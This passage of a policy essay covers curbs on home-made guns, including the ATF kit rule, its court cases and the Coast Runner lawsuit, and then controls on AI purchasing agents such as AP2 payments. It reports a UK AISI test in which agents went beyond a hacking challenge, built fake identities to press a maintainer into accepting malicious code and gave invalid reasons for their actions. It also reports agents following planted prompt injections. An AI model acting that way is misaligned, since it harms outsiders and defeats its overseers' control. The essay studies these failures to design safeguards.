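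The library of gun files that New York may build is the nearest substitute for a mark. It would share one good feature of the banknote system, since manufacturers could all use material from a central source. Weinberg (2026), who worked on recognising gun parts while overseeing trust and safety at a large print service, considers matching against known files too fragile to be effective. But matching would catch people who print a popular file unchanged, and they are probably the closest equivalent to the students who printed $20 notes.

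The number of 3D-printer manufacturers is a smaller obstacle than critics suggest. Weinberg contrasts the concentrated, proprietary paper-printer industry with 3D printing, where people can build a machine from open-source parts in dozens of ways. But the central banks began with leading companies and didn't wait for everyone, and the prosecutors who wrote to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge are trying something similar. Some companies have already acted on their own. Materialise, which makes 3D-printing software and parts, told WHYY that it had launched a feature to block the production of guns. Voluntary adoption, which Parsons was praising, is the part of the banknote precedent that is easiest to repeat with 3D printing.

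A more serious difference is that owners of 3D printers can replace the software. Companies that make paper printers discourage customers from modifying them, according to Weinberg, whereas owners of 3D printers expect to modify theirs, and most of the machines run open-source software. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *3D Printer Surveillance*, compares blocking technology to copy protection, which also tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing particular things. His objection also applies to banknote detection in Photoshop, which runs on general-purpose computers. Central banks could tolerate programs without the detector because other people would examine the notes later, but legislators who want printers to block gun parts can't rely on a later check.

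A law could require 3D printers to run only certified software, which would make them more like copiers. Fabbaloo argues that this would be disastrous for an industry that depends on shared open-source tools. Copier companies already had closed products when central banks approached them, so banknote detection didn't cause this harm.

Banknote detection works without any contact after the sale because the marks on banknotes stay much the same. Gun designs keep changing, so a printer with a library of known files would need regular updates. EFF argues that many printers also lack the computing power to compare files themselves and would have to send every job to a remote service. But a check in the slicing software on the owner's computer could avoid that.

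Relocation locks show that some customers will accept a machine that depends on its maker. But a machine shop may move a mill once in several years, while a print farm can start hundreds of jobs in a day. Requiring permission for each job would be a much greater burden, and Weinberg notes that some legitimate users can't or don't want to keep their printers online. Occasional library updates would be less of a burden, but the library on a printer that stayed offline would gradually become outdated as new designs circulated.

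## Rules on gun-part kits and desktop milling machines

A relocation lock restricts a machine after purchase. Governments can also restrict the sale itself, and American officials have done this for ghost guns, privately made firearms without serial numbers. Since August 2022, a federal rule has treated many gun-part kits as guns, so sellers must run background checks on buyers. California also restricts sales of milling machines designed to make guns.

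### Why a file is seldom enough

Few designs for home-made guns can be printed whole. Most of the files the Swiss researchers found online were for a printed frame or receiver, which still needs ordinary gun parts that the maker has to buy.

Many ghost guns involve no printing. For years, companies sold nearly finished frames and receivers, often called "80%" receivers, alone or in kits with other components and tools. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates gun sales, didn't consider these pieces complete enough to count as guns. So companies could sell them without a serial number or a background check, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains.

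This dependence on bought parts gave the government an opportunity it lacked with files. A kit company has premises, a bank account and inventory, and it has to deal with every customer. Once a file is public, people can copy it without dealing with the publisher.

### What the 2022 rule requires

ATF published its rule on 26 April 2022, and it took effect on 24 August, according to AmmoLand's *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule* (2026). The rule mainly changes definitions. The Gun Control Act of 1968 already covered any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, along with the frame or receiver of such a weapon, but it didn't define "frame" or "receiver". The rule extends the definitions to include parts kits that a buyer could readily turn into a working gun, and partly complete frames and receivers that a buyer could readily finish. It doesn't cover raw materials,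 such as an unformed block of metal.

The rule depends heavily on the word "readily", which describes a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy". Officials weigh eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. They can also consider what comes with the part, and a company that asks ATF to classify a product must submit any tools, instructions and marketing materials it supplies to customers. ATF also cancelled its earlier decisions that particular unfinished parts were not guns, so companies could no longer rely on them.

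Anyone who sells a covered kit as a business needs a federal licence and must put a serial number on the product, check the buyer's background and record the sale. Licensed dealers must now keep their records indefinitely, rather than for 20 years. A dealer who acquires an unmarked home-made gun must mark it within seven days or before passing it on, whichever comes first. People can still generally make guns for their own use without adding a serial number.

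The background check would work much the same way if an AI agent placed the order. The agent could find the kit and fill in the address, but the seller would still need a named person who could pass the check. Most machine shops and print services ask their customers for much less.

### The Supreme Court's decision

Gun manufacturers, gunsmiths and others sued before the rule took effect, arguing that its definitions went further than the Gun Control Act allowed. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, Texas, agreed and struck the rule down. An appeals court also found that the definitions conflicted with the Act. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025.

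Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relies partly on how people use ordinary words. He calls "weapon" an artifact noun, a name for something that people make for a purpose. Such a word can apply to an unfinished object if its purpose is obvious, much as someone might call a flat-packed table a table before putting it together. Gorsuch focused on the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained all the necessary components and took about 20 minutes to assemble, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Act expressly covers starter guns, which also need some work before they can fire a projectile, and Gorsuch found that some kits need no more work than that.

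He reasoned similarly about frames and receivers. Congress required serial numbers on them so that investigators could trace guns, and that requirement would make little sense if a seller could avoid it by leaving the last bit of work to the customer.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, dissented. He pointed out that Congress included things that "may readily be converted" in its definition of a firearm but used no such language for frames and receivers. This is a serious objection, because legislators who include a phrase in one provision and omit it from the next often do so deliberately. Thomas also denied that a kit of parts is a weapon.

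The challengers attacked the rule as a whole, so they had to show that it conflicted with the Act in every application, and a single kit that clearly counted as a weapon was enough to defeat them. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"* that the justices left room for challenges over particular products. The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* suggests that kits that take more expertise or special tools to assemble may fall outside ATF's authority. The Court didn't consider whether the rule violated the Constitution.

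### Where the rule stands now

That constitutional question went back to O'Connor. On 17 August 2026 he ruled that the rule's definitions violate the Second Amendment right to bear arms and are too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The plaintiffs were the Second Amendment Foundation and Defense Distributed, the company behind the Liberator files, which also sells unfinished frames. O'Connor had earlier refused them a preliminary injunction, and in March Defense Distributed (2026) asked for temporary protection while it appealed the refusal.

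Under the Supreme Court's recent approach to the Second Amendment, the government must show that a gun regulation resembles historical ones. Government lawyers cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. According to Thubron (2026), in *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally*, O'Connor rejected the comparison because those laws dealt with accidental explosions and defective products, whereas the ATF rule is meant to help police trace guns and keep them from people barred from owning them. O'Connor also found that private gunmaking was common in early America.

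He held that the eight factors are vague because they don't tell anyone when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a gun. A company deciding whether to sell a half-finished part does need to know whether the sale is a crime. But if the law named an exact stage of manufacture, companies could sell parts that stopped just before it. The trade in "80%" receivers grew up under a definition that left such parts out.

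The ruling protects few people so far. Schwaar's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun* (2026) explains that officials can't enforce the two disputed provisions against Defense Distributed, the foundation or the foundation's current and future members, and that this protection covers only some of the company's products. Other companies must still comply, and state laws on kits are unaffected. NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era "Frame or Receiver"* (2026) welcomes the decision as a "constitutional roadmap for future challenges", but accepts that the relief is limited to the parties. Everytown Law's executive director called the ruling "egregiously wrong" and expected the Justice Department to appeal promptly, according to Reuters' *Biden-era 'ghost guns' restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

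Four days later, another court rejected a complaint that the rule was too weak. California and Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, had objected to the way ATF applies the rule to partly finished receivers for AR-15-type rifles. A trial judge agreed in February 2024 that ATF's interpretation was arbitrary. The appeals court in San Francisco threw the case out 3-0 because neither plaintiff had shown that the interpretation harmed it. Stempel (2026) reports in *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge* that the judges thought most of the alleged harm predated the rule and the rest was speculation about what wrongdoers might do. They didn't decide whether the interpretation leaves a real gap.

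The rule may be in more danger from ATF itself. The Trump administration has defended it in court but has also ordered a review of federal gun regulations. AmmoLand reported in April 2026 that ATF was about to introduce a replacement. ATF was less definite in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May, saying that it was still reviewing its more technically difficult rules and would publish any changes for public comment before adopting them.

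### The Ghost Gunner

In October 2014, Defense Distributed launched the Ghost Gunner, a desktop CNC milling machine that it sold for finishing gun parts. Customers had bought more than 6,000 by July 2018. Such a mill does much of the work that would otherwise require a machinist's skill. The federal kit rule doesn't apply to it because a machine tool is neither a gun nor part of one.

California restricts some milling machines as well as gun parts. Under its law, companies cannot sell a mill whose sole or primary function is making guns unless the buyer has a licence to manufacture them. A machine shop can still buy an ordinary mill, including one that could cut a gun part.

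According to Giffords' *Ghost Gun Company Stopped from Selling Machine in California* (2025), Defense Distributed was barred from selling the Ghost Gunner in California and responded by renaming it the Coast Runner. San Diego County sued the company and several related businesses in May 2024, and Giffords' lawyers helped represent the county. Riggins reported in the *San Diego Union-Tribune* that the county alleged the Coast Runner was the old machine with a new name and paint job. State authorities say that Cody Wilson, the company's founder, aimed the new brand at Californians because he disliked the state's gun laws.

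Chad Flores, who represented Coast Runner in court, replied that its mills are "general machines" that can also make things like screws. He argued that making guns is therefore not their sole or primary function, and that the company has Second Amendment rights, according to Courthouse News.

Flores is right that the machine can make screws, but a law that exempted machines for that reason would apply to almost no mills. To identify a machine's primary function, a court has to consider how the company advertises it, what accessories the company sells for it and who buys it, as well as what it can cut. The case is therefore partly about marketing, and the county's claim about the new name is useful evidence on that point.

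On 3 April 2025 the San Diego Superior Court ordered the defendants to stop selling, transferring, advertising or marketing the Coast Runner in California until the case ends. Giffords' *California v. Coast Runner* says the order also covers any "substantially similar" mill, which should make another name change less useful. Riggins called the order the county's third significant victory in the early stages of the lawsuit. The order is preliminary, so it doesn't settle what the machine is for or whether the law is constitutional.

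The order should make it harder for an inexperienced Californian to buy a machine that comes with a company's help in making guns. It doesn't affect mills that customers already own or sales in other states. The law makes little difference to someone who knows how to use a general-purpose mill.

### What the recovery figures count

The best-known national figures come from a 2025 Justice Department report. Police reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). ATF also counted about 45,240 suspected privately made guns recovered from potential crime scenes from 2016 to 2021, so the 2023 figure equals about 60% of that six-year total.

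These figures include a gun only if police recover it, recognise it as home-made and report it. When guns without serial numbers were rare, officers had less reason to report them because there was no number to trace, so part of the increase may reflect better reporting. Better reporting is unlikely to explain all of a seventeenfold rise, though.

The report doesn't specify how many of the guns were 3D-printed. It says printed guns are increasingly common in crimes, but its total also includes kit guns, so it can't show how quickly either kind is growing. The figures also end 16 months after the kit rule took effect. Police in 2023 were presumably still recovering guns built from kits bought years earlier, so the high count that year is not good evidence that the rule had failed.

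More recent figures from California show that ghost gun recoveries fell by 17% in 2025 and by 37% since 2021, according to the state. If both figures run to the end of 2025, recoveries fell by about 24% from 2021 to 2024, or roughly 9% a year, and then almost twice as fast in 2025.

### Whether the kit rules caused the fall

If the kit rules worked, we would expect a fall that starts slowly and then speeds up, because companies would stop selling unmarked kits but police would take years to recover the existing guns. Several other explanations also fit this pattern.

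One is that gun violence was falling anyway. California's gun death rate reached its lowest recorded level in 2024, according to *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026). With fewer shootings, the police would probably recover fewer guns of every kind. Suppose they recover 10,000 guns one year, including 1,000 ghost guns, and 8,500 the next, including 830 ghost guns. Ghost-gun recoveries would fall by 17%, but their share of all recovered guns would fall only from 10% to 9.8%. The share is therefore a better measure of the kit rules' effect than the number of ghost guns recovered.

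Lawsuits may also have contributed to the fall in recoveries. A company facing years of litigation might leave California even if it expects to win, and the Coast Runner order took one machine off the market in the year recoveries fell fastest. A single mill is unlikely to explain much of the fall, but lawsuits against sellers and rules on what they sell reinforce each other, and state totals can't separate their effects.

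Changes in reporting could raise or lower the figures. Police who have become better at recognising ghost guns would report more of them, which would hide part of any real fall. If some departments gave up specialist ghost-gun teams, they might report fewer even if the number in circulation had not changed.

The federal rule applies in every state, so it can't by itself explain a difference between California and other states. Researchers could compare ghost guns' share of all recovered guns in states that passed their own kit laws with the share in states that didn't. If the share fell at the same rate in both groups, the state laws would explain little of the decline. A larger fall in states with strict kit laws would be much better evidence for those laws than California's total is.

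### Moving from kits to printers

Some people who can't buy a kit will look for another way to get a gun. They might print a frame, which leaves no frame sale for a dealer to check, or buy an ordinary gun illegally. Only those who buy an ordinary gun would drop out of the ghost-gun figures, so a fall in those figures could overstate how many people the rules had disarmed.

A switch to printing would cause the opposite problem. Suppose police recover 100 ghost guns one year, 90 made from kits and 10 with printed frames, and two years later they recover 60 and 23. The total has fallen by only 17%, although kit guns have fallen by a third, because printed guns have more than doubled. If all the extra printed guns came from people who would otherwise have bought a kit, the kit rules would have worked well on kits, but printing would have offset about two-fifths of the gain.

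Criminal cases involving printed guns have risen since 2021, about when governments began to restrict kits. Cheaper printers and better designs would probably have made printing more common even without the kit rules. To measure how far printing has replaced kits, police would have to record whether each ghost gun's frame came from a kit, a mill or a printer, using the same method for several years.

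California's lawyers are already treating 3D printing as the next problem. In October 2026, San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes filament for 3D printers (Sharp, 2026, *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company that sells 3-D*, *Los Angeles Times*). The county alleges that the company made a "strategic business choice" to market filament to Californians for building illegal weapons. It contrasts guns assembled from unfinished parts with guns that people can make from filament on consumer equipment. As evidence of harm, the county cites spools of Polymaker filament that San Diego police recovered that spring from the home workshop of a 16-year-old whom it describes as a would-be school shooter.

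Filament is much harder to control than a kit. A pistol kit has one obvious use, and a desktop mill sold for gunmaking has a main one, but a spool of plastic could become almost anything. The county's case therefore seems to depend even more on marketing than the Coast Runner case does. If the county wins, filament companies will have good reason to stop advertising to gunmakers. Gunmakers could still buy the same plastic, though, and a shop would have no way to tell which customers wanted it for a gun.

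## Limits on the AI agent itself

A shop that sells filament can't tell what a customer will print with it. The company that runs an AI agent is better placed to know, because the user has to tell the agent what to do. The company can also restrict the agent before any order goes out. The available controls are refusals by the model, narrow permissions, spending caps, human approval, logs, and credentials that show a shop which agent is buying and for whom.

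### Restricting what an agent can do

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for a working gun part. But the model has to recognise the danger from what the user tells it, and refusals offer little protection when the request is harmless and the agent goes wrong while carrying it out.

Narrow permissions depend less on the model's judgement. An agent that compares prices needs a tool for requesting quotes but not one for placing orders. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested an agent with more access than it needed. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and had five tools, including one that could run almost any command on the computer. In a task that only required reading and writing files, it used the command tool in 40% of runs. When somebody had planted instructions in the files it was reading, it followed them in 90% of runs. In two further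 scenarios, where passwords or similar secrets were within reach, the agent behaved unsafely every time.

Goel designed the scenarios to expose known risks and ran each one only ten times without safeguards, so these percentages don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Simple restrictions, such as removing the unneeded tool, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour.

An agent can also pick up permissions nobody meant to give it. If a company's agent has access to the purchasing system, an employee who isn't allowed to buy anything could ask the agent to do it. Goel proposes giving the agent only the access the employee already has.

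A spending cap limits what a mistake can cost, and it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. It does less to prevent harm to other people, because a dangerous part may be cheap. It also doesn't limit requests for quotes, which are usually free.

Goel's comparison rates human approval highest for security and lowest for letting the agent work alone. Human approval also leads to approval fatigue when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. A manager who approves forty parts a day may skip the drawings that an engineer approving one bracket a week would probably check. The approval screen can help by showing the part, material, quantity and shop as well as the price.

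Goel also recommends logging every tool the agent uses. Logs are more useful for manufacturing than for many other tasks because parts take time to make. Someone who reads the log each evening can still cancel an order that a shop needs five days to fill.

| Control | Does it still work if the agent misbehaves? | Does it still work if the user wants a dangerous part? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Seldom | Sometimes, if the model recognises the part |
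| Narrow permissions | Yes | Only if somebody other than the user sets them |
| Spending cap | Yes, up to the cap | Hardly, if the part is cheap |
| Human approval | Yes, if the person reads the request | Only if somebody other than the user approves |
| Log | Yes, but only once someone reads it | Only if somebody other than the user reads it |
| Agent credential | Partly, since it shows who is responsible | It may deter the user and help investigators |

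### How an agent pays under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that existing payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. If the engineer is available to approve the aluminium bracket, a purchase under AP2 would go like this:

1. The agent assembles an order with the shop. The shop signs the order digitally, which commits it to supplying those goods.
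2. The agent selects a payment method from the company that holds the engineer's payment details.
3. A trusted screen, which must run on conventional software and not on an AI model, shows the engineer the order. The engineer approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint.
4. The approval creates two signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the payment mandate covers the amount and goes to the payment companies. Both contain a code calculated from the shop's order, so nobody can attach either of them to a different order.
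5. The company that holds the payment details verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token to the shop with the checkout mandate.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against its order, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. Each returns a signed receipt.

The engineer can also approve limits in advance and leave. The limits can cover which shops the agent may use, which items it may buy, the price, the total budget, the dates and how often it may buy again. The agent then signs the final order itself, and the shop and the payment companies check that the order falls within the limits. AP2's documentation recommends that such permission expire as soon as practical, and gives an example that lasts an hour.

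This works less well for custom parts than for shoes, the documentation's example. The limit on items is a list of product codes, and a bracket the agent hasn't designed yet has no code. The engineer could limit the shop and the price instead, but would then be paying for a part without having seen its design. A shop that is unsure about an order can make the user come back and confirm it, and the documentation gives a request without a specific product code as an example. AP2 also lets developers define new kinds of limit, so manufacturers could add one that ties the approval to a particular design file.

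AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something an agent reads change the agent's behavior. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional software to carry out all the checks.

If those checks succeed, the mandates and receipts are good evidence of what the user approved, what the shop agreed to supply and what the user paid. They are not evidence that the item is safe or legal. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, describes the standard as "agnostic to the contents" of the shop's order, so a signed order for a gun part is as valid as one for a bracket.

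The payment companies may know even less about the item. To protect privacy, AP2 gives them the amount, the shop's name and the code that identifies the order, but not a description of the goods. They can stop an agent from overspending, but only the shop can object to the part.

The proof of who approved the order can also vary in strength. The user may sign with their own credential, or the company that provides the agent may sign for them. In the second case, the shop relies on that company to have asked the user properly.

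Other payment organisations are working on the same problem. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops secure login standards, announced that it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to create common specifications. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework. It would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa has already released a new version of its wallet for agents. A shop that receives an order through such a system should at least be able to find the cardholder behind the agent, which an email address doesn't guarantee.

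### The UK test and what it means for identity checks

The best recent evidence on whether agents stay within their limits comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, over 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the challenge and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

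In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left accounts behind, which later agents found and used. AISI investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. It is still unclear how far the agents believed the people they targeted were real.

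Even so, the test suggests a weakness in controlling orders by checking identity: several accounts that support one another may all belong to a single agent. A marketplace that trusts a new customer because other accounts have left good reviews could be misled in the same way. An identity check is useful only if it traces the customer to something an agent can't easily invent, such as a registered business or a person whose documents somebody has verified.

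Accounts can also pass from one agent to another. AP2 offers some protection, because a second agent that found the first agent's advance permission couldn't use it without the first agent's digital key.

A more basic problem is that the customer could have passed a check. Mythos 5 was working for a government institute that had a good reason to run the challenge. If the maintainer had known this, they would have known whom to complain to, but not that the code was malicious. The maintainer stopped the code by judging the contribution itself. A print service should likewise review the part, even when a reputable company's agent orders it.

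The test also shows how slowly people can notice a problem. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team discovered it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The team then contained it within about an hour. A fast machine shop could make and ship a part in three days. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

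Later studies suggest that the behaviour wasn't a fluke. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies produced similar results. These findings weaken the case for controls that rely on what a model says about its own actions. A reviewer should put more weight on the log of what the agent did than on the agent's explanations.

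Newer models have not all improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models, and that it too created fake identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did improve, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But a company still couldn't rely on such a model's restraint alone.

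None of these tests involved buying parts, and a hacking challenge probably encourages rule-breaking more than a request for a bracket does. The rates therefore shouldn't be read as predictions about purchasing agents. AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that its own test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For a purchasing agent, that means putting the spending cap and the approval step in software the agent can't change.

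### When an agent can keep trying

An agent can repeat an attempt with very little effort. In the earlier example of three successive checks, a bad order had a 2.7% chance of passing all of them. If an agent makes 100 independent attempts, each with that same chance, the probability that all of them fail is 0.973^100, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. That chance passes 50% at the 26th attempt.

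A person might give up long before making 100 attempts, but an agent could make that many in a day if quotes are free and instant. Checks that seem strict for a single order can therefore be weak against a persistent customer.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a service can change that. In the simplest case, its software returns the same result each time it checks the same file, so repeating the order gains nothing. A service can also link attempts from one customer, even across different accounts, by comparing payment cards, delivery addresses and the people responsible for the agents. If it stops accepting orders from that customer after three refusals, the chance of success falls from 94% to about 8%.

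The customer could still go to other services. If 20 services each allow three refusals and share no information, the customer gets 60 attempts and has about an 81% chance of success. If the services share their refusal records and apply the limit jointly, the customer again gets only three attempts and has an 8% chance. AP2 could make such records easier to keep, because it already requires a shop that rejects a mandate to return a signed receipt with an error code. However, these codes cover problems with the authorisation, not whether the part is dangerous.

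A rate limit of five new designs a week spreads 100 attempts over 20 weeks. This gives staff more time to notice a pattern, but it helps only if someone is looking for one. The limit doesn't change the chance that any one design passes.

All three measures also affect honest customers. In the earlier example, each check wrongly refused 1% of harmless orders, so about 3% of harmless orders failed at least one of the three. A business that places 100 orders a year would have about a 57% chance of getting at least three mistaken refusals a year. An automatic ban at every service after three refusals would therefore shut out many of the industry's best customers. A person should review the refusals before anyone closes an account, and old refusals that turned out to be mistakes shouldn't count. A limit of five designs a week would also inconvenience an engineer who wants to test ten versions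 of a bracket.

### Who is liable for a harmful order

AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop, the card issuer and the payment processor as possibly accountable when an agent's purchase goes wrong, but doesn't choose between them. AP2's records are meant to help the payment networks work out their own rules.

American law already settles some of the simpler questions about payment. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A user whose agent orders the wrong bracket will therefore usually have to pay for it. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, but that limit may not cover a purchase by an agent that the user had authorised to buy things. A signed mandate would help show what the user had allowed.

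The law is less certain when the part injures someone else. The injured person would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. They could argue that the user supervised the agent carelessly, that the shop ignored an obvious warning, or that the developer sold a defective product. The last claim is difficult partly because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Kiln's terms make users responsible for what their agents do, but an injured stranger never agreed to those terms and could still try to sue Kiln.

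Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove their case, including that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm.

Criminal liability mostly depends on what a person knew or intended. A user who tells an agent to obtain an illegal gun part is in much the same position as one who orders it personally. If the agent orders the part without being asked, and the user neither knew about it nor had reason to suspect it, there may be nobody to convict.

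Two bills that US senators introduced in 2025 would move developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A company that deployed the system could also be liable, for example if it had substantially changed the system. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional uses their AI to serve a client, if they publish enough about how the system works and where it fails. The AI LEAD Act would give developers a strong reason to make their agents refuse doubtful orders, while the RISE Act could shift more of the responsibility to an engineer who let an agent order a faulty part for a client.

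Liability works best against companies with money and a reputation to protect. It could lead a large developer to add an approval step, or a marketplace to keep better records. It is much less likely to influence someone planning a serious crime, or to compensate a victim if the offender has no money.

### Costs to users and models run at home

Each of these controls takes away some of the convenience that makes an agent worth using. If the engineer has to approve every order, the agent can't reorder a part overnight when stock runs out. A cap that is too low may leave a project with half its components. Logs of everything an agent does can contain trade secrets, so a company needs to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

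Companies could reduce these burdens by matching the controls to the risk. An agent might reorder an approved part without asking for approval, as long as the design, shop and delivery address stay the same. AP2's limits on shops, budget and repeat purchases could already support part of this.

Identity rules may be harder on people who don't use a large company's agent. If shops accept only agents from a list of approved providers, someone who runs an open-source agent will have to order by hand. AP2 avoids this problem when users sign with their own credentials, so shops should accept that method too.

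Agents that run on a user's own hardware are also the hardest to control. Developers can't monitor an openly available model once it has been downloaded, and a user with some expertise can train it further to remove its refusals. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for openly available protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", the kind of further training that a user can do at home. The user of a private agent also controls its permissions, approval step and logs, and can switch them off.

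Some limits still apply when a private agent has to buy something. The card issuer can enforce a spending cap, the shop can ask who is responsible for the order, and AP2's checks do not rely on the agent's honesty. None of these limits applies to a part that the user prints at home.
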